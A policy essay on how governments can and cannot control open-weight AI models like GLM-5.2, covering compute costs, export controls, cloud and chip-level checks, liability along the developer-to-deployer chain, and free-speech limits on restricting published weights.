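Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has about 744 billion parameters and uses roughly 40 billion of them for each token, according to Spheron's *Deploy GLM-5.2 on GPU Cloud* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. Pipeshift's *How to Deploy GLM-5.2 for Low-Latency Inference* recommends a one-byte version, which fits on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Such a machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people who want to use GLM-5.2 rent one or pay an inference provider per token.

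A hobbyist can use cheaper hardware. ThakiCloud's *GLM-5.2* describes versions stored at four bits per parameter, about 375 gigabytes, that can run with consumer graphics cards. Most of the weights must then sit in ordinary memory, which makes the model too slow for a commercial service but perhaps fast enough for one person working alone.

Small models can run without cloud hosts or specialized chips. The smallest in DeepSeek's R1 series has 1.5 billion parameters, or 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits in any recent laptop's memory. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a test in which this model produced about ten tokens a second on a processor with no graphics chip. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions of somewhat larger models at home, and Alibaba published its small Qwen3.5 models with instructions for doing so.

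A rule for cloud hosts could therefore affect most use of GLM-5.2 but hardly any use of the smallest models. It will also cover less use over time. Gomes cites estimates that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, which would bring a $300,000 machine down to about $50,000 in five years. Smaller models are also improving. The price of answers as good as GPT-3.5's fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months.

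For now, rented computing is concentrated enough to regulate. Gomes cites a count of 101 cloud regions (groups of data centres) that offer graphics chips, of which 49 are in China or the United States. But the other 52 are spread over 28 countries, any of which could host users who want to avoid a rule that China and the United States had agreed on.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
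| Inference providers refuse a model | Customers who pay per answer | People who rent or own a machine |
| Clouds check their customers' identity | Listed companies that rent under their own names | Front companies; owners of hardware |
| Checks built into chips | Buyers of new data-centre chips | Owners of older chips and ordinary laptops |
| Export licences for weights | Developers, before they publish | Anyone who downloads published weights |
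| Trade blacklisting of a developer | The developer's suppliers | The developer's users |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |

### What a cloud company knows

An inference provider chooses which models it runs and can drop one the same day. A company that rents out whole machines knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how long, but the customer loads the software. Requiring the company to identify its customers would let it turn away those on a government list, but wouldn't reveal that a customer with a clean record was running a copy of GLM-5.2 without safeguards. The company could inspect what its customers load, but hospitals and banks rent whole machines partly to avoid such inspection.

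American rules have only recently begun to use cloud companies to restrict access to computing, and so far mainly against Chinese developers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is suspected of selling such access (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

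A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this loophole. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

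Under the rule, computing is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them, while GLM-5.2 runs on eight. The rule can slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not stop people from running one that is already public. It was not designed to do so. BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on chips. To catch misuse, a government would need a threshold about a hundred times lower, which would cover almost everyone who rents a single machine.

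### Why export law exempts published weights

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the US control list under the code 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever the destination. It excluded open-weight models.

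The legal reason for the exemption is that American export regulations have long excluded published technology and software, since a licence can't keep something from a foreigner who can get it freely. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. Oddly, a company needed a licence to move closed weights to its own servers abroad, but not to release an equally capable model to the whole world. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post with almost the same title as Gomes's paper, complains that the exemption left most open-source AI outside the controls.

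Congress or BIS could try to close the gap by requiring a licence for the first publication, but that would raise free-speech objections. According to a Just Security article on blanket export bans, developers would also have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

The 2025 rule never had much effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, Pillsbury reports. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the entry for closed weights. Published weights are still exempt because the exemption for published material is in older, general regulations.

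### Two models in June 2026

By then the government had already used export law against a closed model in another way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a 12 June 2026 order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

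According to Reddie, officials had acted on an Amazon researcher's report of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without such a workaround.

The next day, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, with no regional limits. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the launch as the market's response to the directive. The weights themselves reached Hugging Face on 16 June, according to Nvidia's *GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai may well have adjusted its advertising to the news, but it can't have trained a model of that size overnight, so the launch is weak evidence that the directive had any effect.

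The timing was partly luck, but the contrast shows the directive's limits. It stopped two models that had account checks, monitoring and a company to receive the letter. GLM-5.2 had none of these, and anyone the directive cut off could download it within days. Under the regulations, offering software for download abroad is plainly an export, but public software is exempt, so the government had no power over the download. It did restrict hosted use, in which the customer never receives the weights, though it is doubtful that this counts as an export. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that recent regulations suggest hosted use isn't a "release" of technology at all.

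However, GLM-5.2 was not an equal substitute for Fable 5. In Z.ai's own later tests, Fable 5 was far better at exploiting software flaws. If Fable 5's safeguards had really failed, switching it off would have denied attackers a capability they couldn't download.

The Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Meanwhile, a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that if the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can regulate remote access under existing law, many other cloud services could also come under export control.

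Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the same episode and argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Judging by the rules so far, the plausible chokepoints are chips, rented computing, hosted access and unpublished weights. Beijing is much better placed than Washington to control unpublished weights, because most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. The Ministry of Commerce's draft approval rule could give Beijing the power to do so, but the automatic approval for open-source technology would leave much of that power unused.

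### What Washington has done about Chinese models

By early December 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models for the general public, though officials had discussed doing so since the summer. Some suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. According to an article in Lawfare, proposals by September included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

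One option was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. A listing restricts what a company can buy but doesn't stop it from publishing models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, and has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

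Financial sanctions would go further, because they can forbid Americans from dealing with a company at all. Customers would have to stop paying for its hosted service, and American inference providers would probably drop its models rather than risk a penalty. But someone who already has an MIT-licensed copy doesn't need to deal with the developer again.

Congress has concentrated on government purchasing, as Homeland Security did in its October order on DeepSeek. Zhou describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October:

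- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models and software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Department of Defense. It names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

The Senate text also covers "derivative models," those substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or distillation. Otherwise, a contractor could rename a Qwen model and sell it to the Pentagon. But an inspector can't detect distillation by comparing weights, and it's unclear whether an American model trained partly on Qwen's answers would count as "substantially" derived. Contractors who can't tell whether a model is covered will probably avoid it. The proposed disclosure rule and the House committees' November report put similar pressure on companies that sell nothing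 to the government.

American AI companies have also acted on their own. In October, Anthropic introduced defences against distillation that it says cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, an influential adviser on AI, suggested that such defences could make government intervention less urgent. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers under pressure by late November, as the government limited their access to chips and American rivals limited their access to models. These restrictions affect the models Chinese developers make next, but don't make the ones they have already published any less available.

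MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would instead require safety testing for all models, whatever their origin. This is fairer than a ban and addresses the danger more directly. But if a Chinese developer refuses the test, the US government's main penalty is to stop American companies from hosting or selling the model, so his alternative needs the same enforcement tools as a ban.

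### Whether a ban could work

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. The argument that a ban could work is that lawful users depend on companies a government can compel. These users download models from a few sites, rent machines or pay inference providers to run the models, and employ lawyers to help them follow the rules. A government could order platforms to remove a model, providers to stop serving it and businesses to stop building on it. Most would obey, and few of their staff could keep running a model the size of GLM-5.2 at home.

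All of that is probably true, but the people who comply with a ban are rarely the dangerous ones, so it could end most use of a model and still leave most criminal groups with access.

Whether this counts as success depends on the ban's purpose. If the worry is that American companies rely on a rival's technology, or that a hidden flaw in one model could spread through thousands of products, then businesses are the right target and the ban works if they comply. If the worry is cyberattacks, the ban takes a cheap tool away from defenders while most attackers keep it. Supporters of a ban on Chinese models often cite both kinds of worry, but the evidence that it would work applies only to the first.

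A ban would also hurt American developers, because so many of their large open models are adapted from Chinese ones. A ban on all open-weight models, including American ones, could undermine its own purpose. According to a second article in Just Security, most governments and universities will build on open models whatever Washington does, so without American ones they would turn to China's.

### Encryption or centrifuges

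Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the opposite case. He argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will run models on private machines or turn to providers beyond the reach of Western law, where nobody can audit them. He also argues that countries without their own chips will then become more dependent on foreign clouds. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* similarly predicts that broad controls would make it harder to see where models go.

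He writes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the code. Controls on physical equipment, such as centrifuges, have worked better because officials can trace it.

The comparison is right about copying model files but incomplete about using them. Encryption software runs on any computer, and so does a small Qwen model, so the 1990s are a good guide for such models. GLM-5.2 is just as easy to copy, but running it well takes eight data-centre chips, which come from a few manufacturers and draw a lot of power. In that respect a large model is somewhat like a centrifuge, at least until the hardware gets cheaper. Gomes himself relies on this difference when he proposes to regulate chips.

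His evidence that use moves out of sight is suggestive at best, because little of it concerns restrictions on open weights. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that determined buyers can evade chip controls. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, a small number for a company training a leading model but enough for more than 600 machines that could run GLM-5.2. He also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. A firm with one disobedient employee counts the same as a firm with a thousand, so the survey can't show how much use a ban would displace. Public tools are also far easier to use in secret than a model that needs its own server.

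The point about dependence is stronger, but it applies only to some restrictions. A rule that stopped developers from publishing weights would hurt countries that can't train their own models, but an American ban on using Chinese models domestically would leave Brazil free to download them. The June directive supports Gomes most directly, since a decision in Washington cut foreign customers off from a hosted model overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect other governments to learn from this, and report that Singapore's national model already builds on Qwen.

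Gomes accepts that restriction can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and expects subsidised access to monitored clouds to keep more users where they can be observed. A government could follow that advice by keeping hosted versions of a powerful open model legal if the host screens prompts and keeps records. Most businesses would then have little reason to use the model elsewhere. The remaining users would be fewer and would warrant more suspicion as a group, but they would still be hard to find.

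### Checks built into chips

Gomes would go further and put the checks in the hardware. The design he discusses most, FlexHEG, seals a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules. Such a chip could prove that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing without revealing the model. He proposes three rules to start with:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
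- The most capable models run only as registered copies on approved hardware.
- Chips check in with an oversight body at intervals, and lose some of their capability if they miss the deadline.

The first rule's size threshold on chips would miss the fine-tuning that removes safeguards, the change that matters most for open weights, unless the threshold were so low that nearly everything was recorded. Gomes himself criticises the EU's AI Act because its computing thresholds miss this fine-tuning, which can cost less than a dollar. The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights because anyone may copy an open-weight model. If every copy needed approval, most people couldn't use the model the developer had published.

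Chip-level controls also can't restrict a model based on what its answers are for. A chip can count calculations or block an unregistered program, but it can't distinguish a defender's search for software flaws from an attacker's.

Some of this gap is technical. The kind of protected computing that could enforce such rules still runs mostly on ordinary processors, and the tests that Gomes cites found graphics chips about twelve times as fast on average. Existing hardware is a longer-lasting problem. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the checks, unchecked chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. Gomes finds this kind of decline reassuring, but the number of old chips would fall only as they wore out, and an attacker needs just a few. For machines that stay offline, he suggests licences that expire unless the owner renews them,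 which could work for new chips but would not restrict old ones or laptops.

The greatest objection to these chip controls is political. Many people choose open weights because nobody can switch the model off, and they would lose that assurance if an outside authority could disable their chips. Gomes takes this objection seriously, citing warnings that governments could use such controls to shut down research or businesses they dislike, and that even allies might refuse chips with a remote off-switch. The June directive makes the worry concrete, since it took effect within hours and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. With the same power over chips, a government could have stopped GLM-5.2 on its users' own machines as well.

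As safeguards, Gomes wants several governments to approve any restriction, public logs that nobody can alter, rules that lapse unless renewed, and seats for civil society groups on the oversight body. China, the United States and the chipmakers would all have to accept this arrangement, so the coordination gap is at least as large as the technical one. If chips slow down when their licences aren't renewed, a government could also get around the joint approval requirement and hurt a rival by delaying renewal. Licences could instead renew automatically unless a majority objected, but then a country that broke the rules could keep its chips at full speed while the others argued.

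## Assigning legal responsibility along the chain

A law doesn't have to control every copy of a model if it can hold the right person responsible for what a copy does. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights. A hobbyist finds the model too cautious and fine-tunes it to give blunter answers, which also removes many of its warnings. The hobbyist uploads the result to a download platform, and an online shop builds this version into its customer assistant. The assistant tells a customer to mix bleach and an acidic descaler to clean her bathroom, and the gas injures her lungs.

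Two kinds of law apply to this chain. Regulation sets duties in advance, and a public authority punishes whoever neglects them. Liability law determines who has to compensate the customer. The shop could owe her a great deal without having broken a regulation, even if the developer broke one and owes her nothing.

### Responsibility according to control

Many proposals start from the idea that people should answer for the choices they controlled. The founder of Drupal, a free system for building websites, makes this case in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es). A model developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. A platform controls what its pages show about a model's origin, which checks it runs on files, and who gets access. A company that builds a product controls what data and tools the model can use, which actions need a person's approval, and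 what the system records. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model.

Drupal works this way already. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on it is responsible for that website. But the project is responsible for how it handles security flaws, so it prepares a fix in private and then tells everyone to upgrade. The essay also compares AI with driving, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

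In the bleach example, each of the four parties had some control over the risk. The shop could have tested the assistant with questions about its own products. The hobbyist could have kept the warnings, the platform could have required him to disclose that he had removed them, and the developer could have made the warnings harder to remove. The principle identifies who could have prevented the injury, but not how to divide the damages among them.

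### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, usually the developer. Gomes explains that the European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
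- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. Developers outside the EU who meet the conditions also don't have to appoint a representative there, so regulators have no local office to contact.

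The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Providers of these models must test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whatever the licence. CFG notes that the voluntary code for complying with these rules acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

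The hobbyist has no such duties unless his changes make him a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, that generally happens when a modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If he can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

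Few modifications come close. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data needs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations:

6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵

The hobbyist would become a provider if his training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the threshold is about 17 million times higher. Even if he trained on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore filtered knowledge, he would fall short by a factor of about 56,000. Merging or quantizing a model takes hardly any training.

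Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the modifications that remove safeguards use too little compute to count. He is right about the effect, but a low threshold would burden many people unnecessarily. Hugging Face has more than a million known derivatives, most of them harmless, and few of the people who made them could prepare a regulatory file. Compute measures the work that went into a change but is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A rule could instead depend on whether someone knowingly removed safeguards from a model above the systemic-risk threshold. That would exempt most hobbyists, so this part of the gap is institutional.

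Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights the provider can do little more than delete its own model page and warn users. Fines are a stronger deterrent, at least for developers with customers or assets in Europe.

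The shop also has a duty under the Act to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but full compliance would not prevent the system from giving the advice about bleach.

### Compensation under the EU's new product rules

The customer's claim for compensation depends on a different law, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

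The shop is the easiest party to hold liable because it made the assistant and so counts as the manufacturer of the finished product, including any free component. It can't escape liability by blaming the hobbyist, because the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's act also contributed to the damage. If the shop refuses to hand over relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. This spares the customer from having to explain the behaviour of a model with an unknown history.

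The developer's position is much less certain, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion would probably cover a university that gives away a model. Under the directive's introductory text, supplying software is commercial if it is done for a price, or for personal data used for most purposes other than improving the software. A free download is harder to classify when it brings in paying customers for another service. Z.ai and DeepSeek, for example, give away weights and sell hosted access to the same models, and a court could regard the free download as advertising for the business or as a separate gift. It is also unclear whether weights count as open-source software when the training code and data are secret.

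Even if the download is commercial, the developer can reply that its model had the warnings when it was published. A manufacturer usually escapes liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product left its control. The customer's lawyers might answer that the model was defective because the warnings were so easy to remove. Courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and after years of cheap fine-tuning a developer could hardly claim to be surprised that someone removed them. But that argument would make nearly every open-weight model defective, so I would not expect a court to accept it readily.

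Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. This would cover a company that sold the blunter model, but a hobbyist who gives it away is probably outside the directive. The customer could still sue him for negligence under national law, where she would have to prove fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

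The platform is unlikely to owe her anything. EU law protects a hosting service from liability for an illegal file until the service knows about it, and a model that gives careless cleaning advice isn't an illegal file.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A company that loses money in a cyberattack has to use other laws.

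### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The example model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so its developer has systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under SB 53. Above that threshold, the largest companies must publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer must publish its safety information when it releases the weights.

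New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both laws apply some duties to every frontier developer and use revenue only to identify the "large" ones. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act would instead exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, which could include a well-funded nonprofit that publishes a very capable model and earns almost nothing from it.

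Neither state law makes the hobbyist a frontier developer, because he used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations himself. By contrast, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have treated a model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a derivative of the original, and required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither version would enable a catastrophe. The bill's liability for "critical harms" and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely were controversial (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Supporters of open-source AI feared that the shutdown requirement would prevent anyone from publishing weights. The final text limited it to copies the developer controlled, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

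Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main approach | What it could mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluators; no binding federal safety standards | A block is useful only before publication |
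| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A developer would need permission to publish |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; liability to third parties | A derivative could leave it unclear who the liable developer is |

The right-hand column is an inference from the powers Hashim and colleagues describe. They say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current review, which excludes open-weight models. Much therefore depends on whether the bill would keep that exclusion.

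The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that it would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. With a hosted model, it is fairly clear whose model acted and who should receive an emergency order. After the hobbyist's changes, the model could be the developer's, the hobbyist's or the shop's. The developer also might not be liable if a criminal tells a model to attack a clinic and it does, because the user intended the attack and the liability is for "unintended" actions.

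Definitions written with hosted models in mind can fail to cover open ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, lists the events that developers would have had to treat as critical safety incidents. One was unauthorised access to a model's weights. This trigger could never apply to a model whose weights are public, because no access to them is unauthorised.

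For now, the customer would have to rely on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. She would probably sue the shop. If she sued the developer, it would object that someone else had changed the model. Claims against the platform would probably fail too, because Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from most claims over what other people upload, though courts have not settled how it applies to model weights. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, proposed by Rep. Lori Trahan, would make suits like hers against a developer easier.

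| Party | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Regulatory duties; product liability uncertain | State duties only above 10²⁶ operations; negligence hard to prove |
| Hobbyist | No duties as a provider; negligence under national law | Negligence under state law |
| Platform | Must act on illegal files it knows about | Probably protected from most claims |
| Shop | Liable as manufacturer if the assistant was defective | The likeliest defendant |

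### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Any American rule that requires permission to publish weights will probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

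The best precedent for developers is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker, because nobody writes them line by line or can read them as an argument or a set of instructions. But researchers do learn from studying them, and a model's answers reflect many choices its developer made.

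Even code that counts as speech can be restricted. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at what the program did. The same reasoning could uphold a rule against publishing models that can help build a biological weapon, but almost certainly not a rule against models that criticise the government.

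Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and a censor who carried the burden of proof. These protections would be sensible for model weights even if courts later decided that weights aren't speech, because they would also limit political abuse of the licensing power. The deadline is the difficult part, because a regulator can end a mistaken delay but can't reverse a release it wrongly allowed when time ran out.

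Most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and foreign companies abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download their models might be able to. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision protected the people receiving the mail, so a ban on downloading Chinese models could raise a similar objection, but only if weights are speech.

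### China's power over releases

The Chinese government faces no comparable obstacle. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a lasting commitment to open weights. Webster points out that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely and the most capable models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible trigger.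 The Ministry of Commerce's draft approval rule could provide a legal route to a crackdown if it dropped the automatic approval for open-source technology.

The duties that come with publishing weights are less developed. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260, the national standards committee behind China's AI Safety Governance Framework, recommends that open-source developers and communities set clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security obligations. Because this is only a recommendation, it gives an injured customer no grounds to sue.

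China's binding rules focus on services. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, as CFG notes, but they make whoever offers a service to the Chinese public (the shop, in the example) responsible for the content the service generates. The measures don't cover an organisation that develops a model without offering such a service.

Chinese courts have also held a platform responsible for users' modifications. In a 2024 case in Hangzhou, users had trained and shared adapters that produced pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman. The courts found that the platform should have noticed the infringement and had contributed to it. Besides hosting the adapters, the platform provided the tools for training and using them, so the ruling may not extend to a site that only offers downloads.

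### Britain's offence of possessing a model

In all these regimes, someone who keeps a harmful model on a private computer and never shares it has broken few rules, if any. By contrast, Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and the offence doesn't require proof that the person produced an image with the generator.

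The offence depends on the words "made or adapted", so it covers an adapter trained to produce such material, but not a general image model merely because it can. Kapoor and colleagues made the same distinction between general and tailored models. The government later added a way for authorised developers and child-protection organisations to test models legally.

A possession offence can apply to a copy that no platform, developer or cloud company can reach. Enforcing it still depends on the police finding the computer, usually during another investigation, so it doesn't close the structural gap. But the offence gives people a reason to delete the file or never download it.

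This approach would be hard to extend to many other models. A generator of child abuse images has no legitimate private use, but a language model without refusals may belong to a criminal, a security researcher or a novelist, and a ban on possessing such a model would apply to all three.

### When the person in control can't be found or can't pay

The principle of control works well in the bleach example because the shop is known and solvent. Suppose instead that the shop goes bankrupt, the hobbyist used a false name, and the developer is a university. The customer may then get nothing, although all three had a chance to prevent her injury.

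Limited funds also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a start-up with €1 million in assets deploys a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing €100 million of harm. The expected harm is €1 million a year, but the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only €10,000 a year. Compulsory insurance would bring the two figures closer together, if an insurer were willing to cover the risk.

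Under the EU's product liability directive, a distributor can become liable when the manufacturer is unknown, unless it names its supplier within a month. EU countries may also choose to set up compensation schemes for victims when nobody liable can pay. Neither measure helps much with a free model from an anonymous account, because the directive may not apply to it. A similar liability rule for download platforms would give them a strong reason to verify uploaders, but it would also end anonymous sharing by people who have done nothing wrong.

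An alternative is to make the original developer liable for later harm. The developer is usually the easiest party to identify and often the richest, and it had complete control of the weights before release. Liability would give it a reason to test more thoroughly and make safeguards last longer.

But holding developers fully liable for every derivative would go too far. A developer can't choose its users, charge them according to their risk or stop careless ones. Large companies might accept the cost or move their releases abroad, while universities and small laboratories would probably stop publishing. The comparison with bars supports a narrower rule. A bartender can see that a customer is drunk, whereas a developer can't see who downloads its weights and can see only its own test results. It would be fair to hold a developer liable if it released a model without testing what hostile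 fine-tuning could do, or ignored the results, and the resulting harm was of a kind those tests would have revealed.

Even this narrower rule handles deliberate misuse poorly. Suppose a criminal downloads the hobbyist's model and uses it to break into a clinic's computers. The clinic has no shop to sue, and although the break-in is illegal everywhere, the criminal is hard to find. Gomes observes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to take care but does not address non-commercial misuse. The clinic could sue the developer, but if comparable models were available, the developer could reply that the criminal would have managed just as well with one of those.

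Compensation is inadequate for the worst cases, since no company could pay for a pandemic. The essay on dri.es would therefore let governments block a release, but only with clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly large-scale harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that level, though he expected one to eventually.

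The condition that blocking must reduce the danger is reasonable for a single decision but risky as a general rule. Suppose an American and a Chinese company are each about to publish an equally dangerous model. The US government could conclude that blocking the American model would only send users to the Chinese one, and the Chinese government could conclude the reverse. Both governments would then allow the release, although blocking both models would have prevented the harm.

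## Institutional changes that would narrow the gaps

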